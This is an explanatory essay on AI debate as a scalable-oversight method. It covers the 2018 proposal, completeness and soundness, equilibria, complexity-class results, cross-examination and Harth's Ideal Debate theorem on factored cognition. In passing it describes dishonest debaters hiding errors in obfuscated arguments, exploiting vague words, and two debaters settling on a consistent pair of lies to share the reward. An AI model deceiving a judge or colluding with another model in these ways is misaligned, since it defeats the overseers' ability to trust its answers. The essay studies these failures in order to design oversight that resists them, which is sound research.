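# Ideal debate: whether AI debate can work in principle, and why that is hard to test

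## The rules of AI debate and what idealising them means

AI debate is a proposed way of training AI systems on questions that people can neither answer nor check unaided. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about an answer in front of a judge, usually a human, who has far less time or ability than they do. The judge picks the winner, and training rewards it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI. They hoped that honest argument would be the best way to win, so that a system that learns only to win would end up telling the truth.

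Ideal debate is the same game without the engineering problems. The debaters follow the rules and play as well as they can within stated limits. These limits matter a lot, and researchers have used at least two quite different sets.

### Why direct feedback runs out

Developers train language models on human feedback by having people rate outputs and training the model to produce more of what they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they probably can't. An AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science and hands in a paper. It may have computed hundreds of statistics for different subpopulations and then written up the most surprising one. Choosing a result this way undermines the finding, but the instructions may never have mentioned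 it, and even an expert would struggle to detect it in the finished paper.

When raters miss such things, they reward whatever looks right. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano expected that when nobody has the right answer to compare against, almost any incentive scheme would favour what sounds plausible to the supervisors over what the model thinks is the best answer. Debate is one of several proposals for scalable oversight, the task of giving accurate feedback on work that is hard for supervisors to check.

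Irving and colleagues introduce debate by considering how a person can supervise increasingly hard tasks. If a task is easy, the person can demonstrate it. Some tasks, such as making a robot do a backflip, are too hard to demonstrate, but a person can still recognise when they go well. On harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for a person to notice, so one might train a second system to point them out. But an alleged flaw may itself be bogus, so somebody has to explain what is wrong with the objection, and that explanation can be disputed too. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until a person can settle the point.

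### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, though they may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and names a winner, having been told, roughly, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. Many later papers use a simpler form in which the first debater, Alice, gives an answer and defends it, and the second, Bob, attacks it.

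The reward is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's lies. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but saw that without an independent test of honesty, the two could settle on a consistent pair of lies and both receive the reward.

Training works by self-play, the method behind the Go program AlphaZero. Two copies of one model play each other repeatedly, and the model shifts towards whatever wins. Using copies also keeps the two sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. Since human time is expensive, another model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the judge in most rounds. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

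Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example from software in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice submits a large, complicated change to a program, and Bob reviews it. Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice defends her code by tracing through the function step by step. Bob disputes one step, a call to an outside library, saying that the library doesn't behave as Alice claims. Alice cites the library's documentation. Bob replies that the program in use runs a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge can then look up the version number in a minute, without understanding the rest of the change.

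In that minute, the judge has directly learned only a fact about a version number. The dispute is part of a larger *debate tree*, in which the claim that the code works rests on supporting claims, and those rest on others, down to the leaves, which are claims a judge can decide directly. The debate followed one path from the top of this tree to one leaf. If Bob is right about the version, Alice's defence of that function fails, and so does her claim that the change is sound. If Bob is wrong, the judge may conclude that the whole change is sound only by assuming that Bob, wanting to win, would have raised a real bug had there been one. Barnes made this point in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, saying that the verdict in a single transcript is evidence about the answer only if the losing side was raising the criticisms worth raising.

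Whether debate works therefore depends on how well the debaters play and on whether good play favours the truth. Irving and colleagues expressed the second condition as a claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They wrote that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical matter.

### What counts as success

Theorists borrow their standard of success from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. A protocol, meaning the rules of the debate and the rewards, has to meet two conditions. *Completeness* means that a debater who honestly defends a correct answer can win whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that a debater who defends a wrong answer can be beaten. A protocol needs both, because it could achieve completeness alone by accepting every answer, or soundness alone by rejecting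 every answer.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) expresses this with two probabilities, c above one half and s below it. Alice argues "yes" to a yes-or-no question. If "yes" is correct, an honest Alice gets the judge to accept "yes" with probability at least c against every possible Bob. If "yes" is wrong, an honest Bob keeps that probability to at most s against every possible Alice. Repeating the debate widens the gap between the two numbers, so they need not be close to 1 and 0. If c is two thirds and s is one third, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

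If these conditions hold, honest play can win, but they don't guarantee that training will produce it. To study whether it will, theorists look at the *equilibria* of the game, which are pairs of strategies where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. A strategy here is a debater's whole way of playing across all questions, not a move in one debate.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the kinds of equilibrium differ. In its *Nash equilibrium*, the kind just defined, both players choose at random with equal chances, and neither can do better by switching. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the follower will see it and give the best reply. If one player has to show a hand first, the follower wins every time. A *dominant strategy* does at least as well as any alternative no matter what the opponent does, and in a dominant-strategy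 equilibrium both players have such a strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has no dominant strategy, since every hand loses to another.

The definition with c and s makes honesty dominant, meaning that a single honest strategy, fixed in advance, must succeed against every opponent. The protocol in the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues has a weaker soundness guarantee. For every dishonest Alice, there is some Bob who beats her on average over the questions, but it may be a different Bob for each Alice. No single Bob is guaranteed to beat every dishonest Alice, much as every move in rock-paper-scissors can be beaten but no move beats all the others.

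Both debaters keep changing during training. If honesty is a dominant strategy, each has a fixed target however the other plays, whereas if Bob's best play depends on Alice's, his target moves whenever she changes hers. Li and colleagues, whose protocol makes honesty dominant, say that training for this kind of equilibrium is much more stable and tractable in practice. This is plausible, but a proof about equilibria cannot establish it, because it is a claim about learning. Irving and colleagues had already imagined a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies because there are none to catch, and then one returns to lying and wins for a while.

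The number of equilibria also matters. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) described the aim as convergence to a Nash equilibrium in which both copies of the system try to be helpful to the user. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test, that *every* equilibrium should lead Alice to answer almost all questions correctly. The stricter test is the right one if nobody can choose which equilibrium training will reach. Training may also fail to reach any equilibrium. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should settle on optimal play, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) still found it quite uncertain whether the usual training methods would reach it in a realistic time.

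### Solving, checking and debating

To say how much a debate can achieve, theorists need to measure how hard questions are. They use complexity classes, which group problems by how the resources needed to solve or check them grow with the size of the problem.

The class *P* contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. For a question 100 symbols long, a method that takes the cube of the length needs a million steps, while one that takes 2 to the power of the length needs about 10³⁰, which is too many to be practical. P is roughly the set of problems that are feasible to solve.

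*NP* contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that one can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof might take far longer. An example is whether a university can fit all its exams into ten slots so that no student has a clash. Finding such a timetable may be very hard, but checking a proposed one is easy, if tedious.

*PSPACE* contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins a game of Go with a turn limit if both sides play perfectly. No short certificate of the answer is known in general, because a winning plan has to include a reply to everything the opponent might try. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Nearly everyone in the field believes that each class is strictly larger than the one before, though nobody has proved it.

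Irving and colleagues matched these classes to kinds of supervision. They replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure H, which reads a statement and returns true or false. If H answers the question q directly, as H(q), supervision reaches P. If a system proposes a solution x and H only checks it, the question becomes whether there is an x that makes H(q, x) true, and supervision reaches NP. With an opponent, the question becomes whether there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) is true. Alice picks x and Bob picks y, so this is a debate of two turns. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and when the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, optimal debate reaches all of PSPACE. This is the main theorem of the 2018 paper. They called this an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE, but they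 took it to suggest that the judge's weakness need not be what limits a system.

### Two kinds of ideal debater

That result depends on debaters with unlimited computing power. Under this idealisation, if Alice's argument contains a flaw, Bob finds it, and if a good reply exists, Alice knows it. This leaves only the rules and the judge to study, which simplifies the mathematics, so researchers still use the assumption. For example, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) assumes two all-powerful debaters and examines how few queries the judge needs to make.

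Under the other idealisation, the debaters have equal but limited power and play as well as that power allows. This is much closer to two copies of a trained model. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask that a protocol make both debaters honest at equilibrium, and that this still hold when the debaters have realistic limits on computation. The debaters' power is often not strictly equal. In the 2026 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Bob may use somewhat more computation than Alice, and the computation he needs is measured relative to hers instead of against a fixed budget. The 2023 protocols of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras deliberately make the debaters unequal, so that an honest debater limited to polynomial time has to beat a liar with unlimited computation.

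People confuse the two idealisations partly because the first looks like an exaggerated version of the second. Barnes and Christiano explain that people hoped a trained model, despite its limited computing power, would represent problems compactly enough to behave as if its power were unlimited. It would unpack for the judge only the small part of its reasoning in dispute. By 2020 Barnes and Christiano thought this too optimistic. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has enough computing power to verify.

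The reason is that two equally powerful debaters can face tasks of unequal difficulty. Alice may only need to hide one error in a long argument, while Bob has to find it. Bob can always do this if his power is unlimited. But if he has the same limits as Alice, he may be sure that there is an error without knowing where it is. Alice may then win with an argument whose error she couldn't find or fix herself. Researchers call this kind of argument an obfuscated argument.

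Unlimited power helps the dishonest debater as well as the honest one. If the judge is a person rather than a formal procedure, a debater of unlimited ability might find a persuasive falsehood that no limited debater would find. We can therefore infer little about one kind of debater from a proof about the other without a further argument connecting them, and a failure that occurs under one set of ideal conditions may not occur under another. The judge must also be specified. In 2020 Rafael Harth defined a game called Ideal Debate, which pairs maximally powerful debaters with a human judge, whereas most of the theorems replace the human with a mathematical stand-in.

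It is hard to establish whether honesty wins under such conditions. In 2021, Filan asked Barnes what would show that a set of debate rules is good enough for training powerful AI, if people had tried to break the rules and failed. Barnes said that this was very hard and that she did not expect strong assurance. She hoped to find principled arguments that a given rule excludes a whole class of dishonest strategies, which would be a bit better than reporting that some humans had tried and given up.

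## What unlimited debaters can prove to a limited judge

Barnes was hoping for arguments that exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies at once. A 2018 theorem by Irving and colleagues excludes all of them, provided that the debaters have unlimited computing power and a formal procedure replaces the human judge. The theorem states that debate reaches all of PSPACE, meaning that for any problem in this class, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many moves gives the right answer. The proof is two sentences long because it relies mostly on a textbook theorem.

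### Turning a question into a game

A *quantified formula* is a statement about yes-or-no variables, each introduced by "there is" or "for every". The textbook theorem shows that a computer can translate any question in PSPACE, in polynomial time, into a quantified formula that is true exactly when the answer is "yes".

The debate is a game on this formula. Alice claims that the formula is true and Bob claims that it is false. They go through the variables in order, with Alice choosing a value for each "there is" variable and Bob for each "for every" variable. The judge then puts the values into the formula and works out whether the result is true. If it is, Alice wins.

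The variables x and y can each be 0 or 1. The statement "for every x there is a y that differs from x" is true. Bob picks x first, Alice picks the other value for y, and she wins whichever value Bob picked. The reordered statement, "there is a y that differs from every x", is false. Alice has to defend it and must now pick y first, so Bob picks the same value for x and she loses. In both games the judge only checks whether x and y differ.

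The argument that this works for longer formulas starts from the end, when only the last variable is unset. If that is a "there is" variable, Alice can win exactly when at least one of its two values makes the formula true, which is what "there is" means. If it is a "for every" variable, she can win exactly when both values do. The same reasoning then applies to the variable before it, and so on back to the first. So if the formula is true, Alice has a strategy that wins whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob has one that wins whatever Alice does. In the definition of completeness and soundness, this means c is 1 and s is 0.

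With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to set them. A computer checking a billion of these per second would need about 40 trillion years. The debate takes 100 moves, and the judge checks one line of play.

A debate of this kind cannot go beyond PSPACE either. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) points out that a computer can work out who wins by trying the lines of play one at a time and backtracking. This may take a very long time, but the computer only needs enough memory for one transcript, which is no longer than what the judge can read.

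### Halving the dispute

The part of the proof that looks most like an argument is hard to see once the computation is translated into a formula. A computation with only 100 bits of memory can run for around 2¹⁰⁰ steps before it has to repeat itself. Suppose Alice makes a false claim about the state in which such a computation ends. In Irving and colleagues' proof, she must also state what was in memory halfway through. At least one half of the computation, as she describes it, must then contain a mistake, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice gives the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and after about 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. The computation has to be deterministic, so that each step has only one right outcome.

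The same method works for counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and she says there are five primes from 1 to 10 and four from 11 to 20. Bob disputes the five. Alice then says there are three from 1 to 5, which is right, and two from 6 to 10, which is wrong because 7 is the only one. Bob disputes the two. Alice says there is one from 6 to 8 and another that is either 9 or 10. Bob disputes the second of these, so Alice has to name the number, and the judge finds that it isn't prime.

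For numbers of up to 200 binary digits, this debate takes about 200 rounds. The judge adds up some counts and tests one number. Calculating the count directly would take about 10³⁰ steps with the best algorithm Irving and colleagues cite.

In this game, Bob can reliably point at the right half only if he knows how many primes each half contains, which is nearly as hard as the original question. His task only seems easier than Alice's because she has to invent a new false count in every round, while he just points at one half. The theorem gives the debaters unlimited computing power, so neither lying nor refuting is hard for them. It therefore can't show that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which is the informal claim behind debate. It proves that a winning reply to a false claim always exists, but doesn't address whether a debater with limited power can find that reply or whether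 a person would recognise it.

Debate does not give the judge a proof of the answer. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares training methods by the problems they can reach. It counts a method as reaching a class if the judge could trust its answers *on the condition* that the model is optimal, even if the judge couldn't verify them. If we count only the answers that the judge can verify without assuming optimal play, debate reaches only NP.

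### Cross-examination

Theorists had treated "there is" and "for every" as the moves of two players long before anyone proposed AI debate. Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer showed in *Alternation* (1981) that a machine that alternates between these two kinds of choice can solve, in polynomial time, exactly the problems in PSPACE. Later work varied what the players could see. In Feige and Kilian's *Making Games Short* (1997), each player exchanges private messages with a referee who can toss coins. With polynomially many rounds, these games can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. EXP contains PSPACE and is probably larger, so hiding information from the players can probably make a game more powerful.

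Barnes and colleagues arrived at a related idea while running debates between people about physics puzzles, because the dishonest debaters kept exploiting vague words. One puzzle was about an iceberg with an air bubble in it, floating in a tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change, or just the ice, whose displacement does increase, though this doesn't imply that the tub overflows. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater could pick the meaning that made that step true.

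To fix this, they let a debater question earlier copies of the opponent, which don't know what has happened in the debate since. If the copies all give the same meaning, the opponent has to keep to it, and one of the two steps fails. If they give different meanings, the debater can show the judge the contradiction.

In theory, this raises debate from PSPACE to *NEXP*, the exponential version of NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. Suppose the exam timetable from earlier has 2¹⁰⁰ exams, with a short rule that determines which pairs clash, and Alice claims that ten slots are enough. Her timetable would be too long to write down. In an ordinary debate, Bob would name two clashing exams and Alice would say when each takes place, but she could make up two different slots for whatever pair he named.

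With cross-examination, Bob picks a pair of exams and asks one copy of Alice for the slot of the first and another copy for the slot of the second. Neither copy knows which pair he picked. If the copies always give the same slot for the same exam, Alice has in effect committed to a complete timetable. If no valid timetable exists, hers must put some clashing pair in the same slot, and an unlimited Bob knows which pair. If the copies' answers vary, he can repeat a question until two copies contradict each other.

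*Weak HCH accesses EXP*, a follow-up to Hubinger's post, accordingly lists plain debate under PSPACE and debate with cross-examination under NEXP. It lists several rival training proposals under EXP, which lies between the two.

Reaching the higher class may make training harder. Barnes and colleagues suspected that the game with cross-examination has no equilibria, because a debater must be unpredictable to an opponent that is a copy of itself while still agreeing with the copies on its own side. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other, teammates lose unless they show the same hand, and they have no secret way to agree on one. An honest debater can avoid the problem by sticking to one consistent account, but training may go through a lot of dishonest play before it produces an honest debater. Prover-estimator debate,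 which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, omits cross-examination, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists reintroducing it as an open problem.

### Why one prover is not enough

Classical theory seems to make the second debater unnecessary. Shamir proved in 1992 that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the true answer to any problem in PSPACE, as long as the verifier can ask random questions. One AI system answering a judge's random questions would be simpler than a debate.

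Shamir's proof turns the formula into a polynomial by replacing "x and y" with x × y, and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The polynomial gives the same result as the formula when the variables are 0 or 1, but it can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as 5 or 17. The prover makes claims about such polynomials, and the verifier tests them at random numbers. Two different polynomials of degree 100 in one variable agree in at most 100 places, so if the verifier chooses from a billion numbers, a false claim passes a test with probability at most one in ten million.

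Now suppose the formula includes the question of whether a contract clause is fair, which only a person can answer. The person can judge the clause as written, with every bit of its text either 0 or 1. But setting the third bit to 17 doesn't produce a clause that anyone could judge, so the verifier has no answer to test at that value.

Theorists model this person as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A proof *relativises* if it still holds when everyone involved can consult any such box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023, citing work from 1994, that Shamir's theorem is false once computations can use a black box. The theorem about debate still holds, because Alice and Bob still choose values one variable at a time, and the judge still checks one line at the end, passing any questions in it to the person unchanged. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai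 and Xi, 2026) quotes UK AISI's alignment team as claiming that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. This is a rule of thumb, since nobody has proved that human judgment lacks structure that a cleverer protocol could use.

Chen and colleagues look for conditions under which one prover is still enough. They start from Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's 2025 result that no single-prover system relativises for all computations. The result of some computations depends on every oracle answer, so the verifier would have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the answers change. To change the result, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than that fraction, so spot checks can catch the lie. In their protocol that needs the fewest checks, the number grows in proportion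 to 1/ε, so a computation that tolerates one per cent of wrong answers needs about a hundred. This protocol protects only against dishonest provers limited to polynomial time, but another version with more checks protects against unlimited ones.

A single query is provably enough if the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial. A database can be rewritten in this form, but it is hard to see how to do the same when the oracle is a person.

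Robustness is a strong condition. One of Chen and colleagues' opening examples is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one ruinous clause makes the whole contract unacceptable, the verdict depends on a tiny fraction of the judgments. Random checks will probably miss that clause, whereas in a debate Bob would point to it. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for instance by asking several people the same question. This helps with careless judges, but the answers about the bad clause would still be a tiny fraction of the total.

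The 2018 theorem assumes optimal play and shows that whoever defends the right answer can then win. Chen and colleagues also object that debate needs one of the two systems to be truthful, but the theorem doesn't assume this. The objection is more serious for trained systems, which may both be far from optimal.

### How little the judge has to read

Even a judge who checks only one line of play may have a lot to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits, from the question and the transcript together, that a judge must read to always reach the right answer. Only the bits the judge reads count, so the transcript can be any length.

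The main method treats a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob gives the number of one gate that she got wrong. The judge reads this number, the output Alice claimed for that gate, and the gate's two inputs. Naming one of m gates takes log₂ m bits, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits.

This method also works on the judge's own procedure. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out how the judge would reach a verdict, and Bob disputes one step. The paper uses this to prove that the problems debate can efficiently decide are exactly those for which the amount the judge must read grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. Strictly, this class is PSPACE/poly, or PSPACE with a fixed hint of polynomial length for each question length.

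The judge can't do much better than this. Each bit the judge reads can determine where to look next, so with k bits there are fewer than 2ᵏ places the judge might ever look. If the answer can depend on any of the question's n bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which takes about log₂ n bits. Letting the judge look at random places, and be wrong up to a third of the time, lowers this bound by only three bits.

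The paper concludes that for a question of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 queries "regardless of the computational complexity of the problem". This is too strong, because 20 is roughly log₂ of a million, which is only the lower bound. The number of bits the paper proves sufficient depends on the size of the circuit, and is 43 for a circuit of 10¹² gates and 63 for one of 10¹⁸. Both numbers are still very small, and it would be hard to show that any particular problem needs many more bits than the minimum. A proof that the judge must read log₂ n + 6 bits for some NP problem with n-bit inputs would imply that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates, and the best bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5n.

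We can't convert 43 bits directly into a person's time. The method needs a circuit that everyone knows, so that Alice can write out every gate, but nobody has such a circuit for human judgment. If the disputed step is a question for a person, they have to read the whole question and answer it. Brown-Cohen and Irving, in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, count these questions instead of bits. They report that, under some assumptions about the computation, if people could judge it correctly by answering many questions, then a suitable debate needs only a constant number of questions, however long the computation is. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open how human judgments would affect its own count of bits, and whether that count stays logarithmic when the debaters have limited power.

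### What the proofs take for granted

The theorems about PSPACE, NEXP and bits read all assume debaters who can compute anything. In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader argued that we can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P. If so, nobody could build the optimal players, and arguments about how they behave wouldn't show that real systems are safe. Another commenter replied that knowing what happens at the optimum is still useful, and that he trusts a learning algorithm more if it provably finds the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. I think this reply works only if nearly optimal debaters behave nearly as well as optimal ones, and these theorems don't show that they do.

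The judge must also never make a mistake. High average accuracy isn't enough, because the debaters choose which of the 10³⁰ lines the judge sees, and an unlimited liar can steer towards one that the judge gets wrong. The 2018 theorem also lets us choose a different judge for each problem, but we can't design a human judge to suit the problem. Even "polynomial time" is a poor description of what people can compute. The second commenter pointed out that he can solve small instances of puzzles that are intractable in general, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

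The last premise is that every statement is exact. In a quantified formula, x = 1 means the same thing on the last move as on the first. The iceberg debates lacked these fixed meanings. Cross-examination can catch a debater who switches between two meanings, but before the game starts, someone must turn the question into a formula, or at least into a claim that breaks into steps with definite answers. The textbook theorem guarantees that this is possible for problems in PSPACE, but not for a question like whether a contract is fair.

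## Ideal Debate with a human judge: when an answer can be broken into checkable steps

Ideal Debate is Harth's game with maximally powerful debaters and a human judge. It needs no formula because the question is in English and the debaters break the answer into smaller claims as they go.

Alice gives an answer and explains it with a list of statements, one of which always has the form "these statements together imply the answer". Bob's only move is to point at one statement on the list. Alice then either explains that statement with a new list of the same kind or ends the debate. If she explains it, Bob points at a statement on the new list, and they continue in this way. If she ends the debate, the judge tries to verify the last statement Bob pointed at, and Alice wins if the judge succeeds. If the judge thinks the statement is false, or is only 80 per cent sure that it is true, Bob wins.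 Alice has to end the debate after a finite number of moves.

Because the list includes the claim about implication, nobody can accept everything on it and still reject the answer. Harth could have given Bob a special move for objecting to an inference, but he saw no sharp distinction between inferences and facts. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many primes sounds like a fact, but the axioms of mathematics also imply it.

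For example, suppose the question is what 987 × 123 comes to. The judge knows her times tables and can add a short column of numbers, but makes mistakes with longer multiplications. Alice answers 121,401 and gives this explanation:

- 987 × 100 = 98,700
- 987 × 20 = 19,740
- 987 × 3 = 2,961
- 98,700 + 19,740 + 2,961 = 121,401
- These four statements imply that 987 × 123 = 121,401.

Bob points at 987 × 3 = 2,961. Alice explains that 900 × 3 is 2,700, 80 × 3 is 240, and 7 × 3 is 21, that these add up to 2,961, and that these steps together prove that 987 × 3 = 2,961. Bob points at 80 × 3 = 240. Alice stops explaining, the judge verifies it, and Alice wins.

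### The hardest statement Bob can reach

Harth assigns every statement s a number d(s), which measures how hard it is for a particular person to verify that s is true. A statement can be easy to understand but hard to verify. For example, most people can understand the claim that, given any finite list of primes, one can construct a prime that isn't on it, but many would struggle to verify it. A short statement like "y = ab" can also be hard to verify, because it may depend on definitions from earlier in the debate. We can choose the scale so that 1 is the greatest difficulty the judge can manage.

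An all-powerful Alice can decide in advance how she would explain every statement Bob might point at, and where she would stop. This plan is a debate tree, T, and Bob's choices determine a path through it to one leaf. If everything Alice says is true, Bob can win only by reaching a leaf that the judge fails to verify, so he goes for the hardest one. The difficulty of the tree is therefore the difficulty of its hardest leaf:

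d(T) = max d(s), over all leaves s of T.

Alice knows this and picks the tree whose hardest leaf is easiest. She wins exactly when

min d(T) ≤ 1, over all debate trees T for the correct answer.

In the multiplication example, suppose 987 × 3 and 987 × 20 have difficulty 2 for this judge, and times tables and short sums have difficulty 0.5. If Alice planned to stop after her first explanation, her tree would have difficulty 2, and Bob would beat her by pointing at either product. By planning to explain both products further, she lowers the tree's difficulty to 0.5.

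A well-chosen explanation can also let the judge skip most of the problem. In a mathematical proof, Alice might claim that a function with two useful properties exists, and derive the answer from those properties. If Bob disputes the derivation, the judge can check it without seeing how to construct the function, which might take pages. Bob might instead dispute that the function exists, in which case the judge doesn't need to know how the proof uses it.

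### Harth's theorem

Let D₀ be the set of true statements that the judge can verify directly. D₁ contains these and every statement that has an explanation consisting only of statements in D₀. D₂ extends D₁ in the same way, and so on. For the judge above, 7 × 3 = 21 is in D₀, 987 × 3 = 2,961 is in D₁, and 987 × 123 = 121,401 is in D₂. Harth proved that Alice can win a question by honest play exactly when its correct answer is in one of these sets.

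The proof goes up one level at a time. If the answer is in D₀, Alice can stop immediately and win. Suppose she can win on everything in D₁. An answer in D₂ has an explanation whose statements are all in D₁, so she has a winning tree for each of them. She joins these trees under the answer, so whichever statement Bob points to, he enters a tree whose leaves the judge can verify. The same argument then covers D₃ and each level above it.

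For the other direction, suppose Alice has a winning tree for some answer. Removing the answer from the top leaves a winning tree for each statement in her explanation, and each of these trees is at least one level shorter. Repeating this eventually leaves only single statements that the judge can verify, which are in D₀. As we go back up the tree, each explained statement belongs to the next set, so the answer also belongs to one of the sets.

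The theorem covers only an honest Alice. Suppose she falsely claims that 987 × 123 = 121,501. At least one statement in her explanation must be false, because if they were all true, including the claim that they imply the answer, the answer would be true too. She can choose where to put the error. For example, she can claim that 987 × 3 = 3,061, and defend that by claiming that 80 × 3 = 340. But Bob can follow the error from one list to the next, as in the debate about counting primes. When Alice stops, the judge is checking a false statement, so she can win only if the judge wrongly verifies it, which the theorem does not rule out.

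### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is true almost by construction, since the sets D₀, D₁, D₂, … grow in the same way as the trees. It is still useful because it lets us predict the result of a contest between two all-powerful players without studying the players. The result depends only on what a person can verify and on which explanations exist. A weaker Alice might miss the best explanation, and a weaker Bob might miss the worst statement. Harth didn't know whether these effects would cancel out.

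Whether debate works then depends on whether answers break down into steps that a person can check. The assumption that they do is called the *factored cognition hypothesis*. Ought, a research organisation, introduced the term factored cognition for reasoning that people split into many small and mostly independent tasks. In Harth's version for debate, the hypothesis is that the correct answer to every question in some set has a debate tree whose leaves the judge can all verify. The theorem gives no reason to believe this about any particular set of questions.

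The theorem also allows the tree to have any finite depth. A real debate has to end, so it needs a tree with at most some fixed number of levels. The AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought that presumably not every question has such a tree. The limit applies only to depth, so a short debate can still cover an enormous tree, as with quantified formulas.

### Checking a breakdown and finding one

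Factored cognition also underlies *HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH", an imaginary tree of people. A person has, say, an hour to answer a question and can pass smaller questions to copies of herself, who each have an hour and can consult further copies. HCH is the ideal form of iterated amplification, an alternative to debate. In iterated amplification, developers train a model to imitate a person, let the person consult that model, train a new model to imitate the person with this help, and repeat. If the imitation is good enough, each new model behaves like a deeper tree of people than the last.

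In a debate, Alice finds the breakdown and the judge checks one step of it, while the people in HCH have to find the breakdown themselves, without knowing the answer. Harth compares Alice to a professor choosing the cleanest way to demonstrate a result, and HCH to a student trying to work it out.

This makes no difference for 987 × 123, because almost anyone would split it up in the same way. It does make a difference for the claim that there are infinitely many primes, which has a short proof that many people could check but would never have thought of. The proof takes any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be missing from the list.

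Harth uses a toy case to show how large the gap can be. Suppose a correct answer has 10,000 possible explanations. One consists only of statements with difficulty 1, and each of the others includes a statement with difficulty 10¹⁰⁰. If a person in HCH has time to try 100 explanations at random, she has a 1 per cent chance of finding the easy one. Alice can search all 10,000, so she always finds it, and the judge can verify it. With a million explanations, the person's chance falls to 0.01 per cent, while Alice still always finds the easy one.

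The person could ask 100 copies to try 100 different explanations each. Harth excludes this brute force because iterated amplification has to train a model that imitates the whole tree, and a model can imitate an exponentially large search only if there is some shortcut. Shah was not convinced, because a tree in which everyone consults two copies contains about 10³⁰ people at a depth of 99. If imitation were perfect, training would need only 99 rounds to reach that depth, and he thought even a hundred times as many would be reasonable. With so many people, something close to brute force seems much more feasible.

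Harth also doubted HCH because people who work on a hard problem for years keep changing their questions as the answers come in. If each answer adds 10 per cent to what someone understands, her understanding grows about sevenfold after 20 questions and about 190-million-fold after 200, though real progress is much less regular. Someone with an hour may get through only 20 questions, and a copy has to fit whatever it has learned into a written message. The objection matters less for debate, where Alice has already found the right questions and only has to put them in words the judge can follow.

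In the comments on Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Shah explains the difference using two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can correctly answer any question, either directly or by splitting it into subquestions and combining the subanswers. The weak version requires only that a tree of subquestions exists in which a person can verify the answer at each leaf, and can verify every other answer assuming the subanswers below it are correct. HCH and iterated amplification need the strong version, while debate needs only the weak one if the debaters are powerful enough to find the tree.

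Shah's weak version also requires that the person never verify a wrong answer when the subanswers are right. Harth could leave this condition out because his theorem is only about honest play. He concluded that it makes no sense to talk about "the" factored cognition hypothesis, since HCH might fail on questions that debate can handle.

### Answers that may not break down

An argument that relies on concepts the judge doesn't know is a harder case for the hypothesis than arithmetic. Harth takes a textbook exercise in linear algebra and splits the proof into seven claims. One is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾, which anyone who remembers school algebra can check. Only two of the seven require explaining technical terms such as "eigenvector" or "nilpotent" to the judge.

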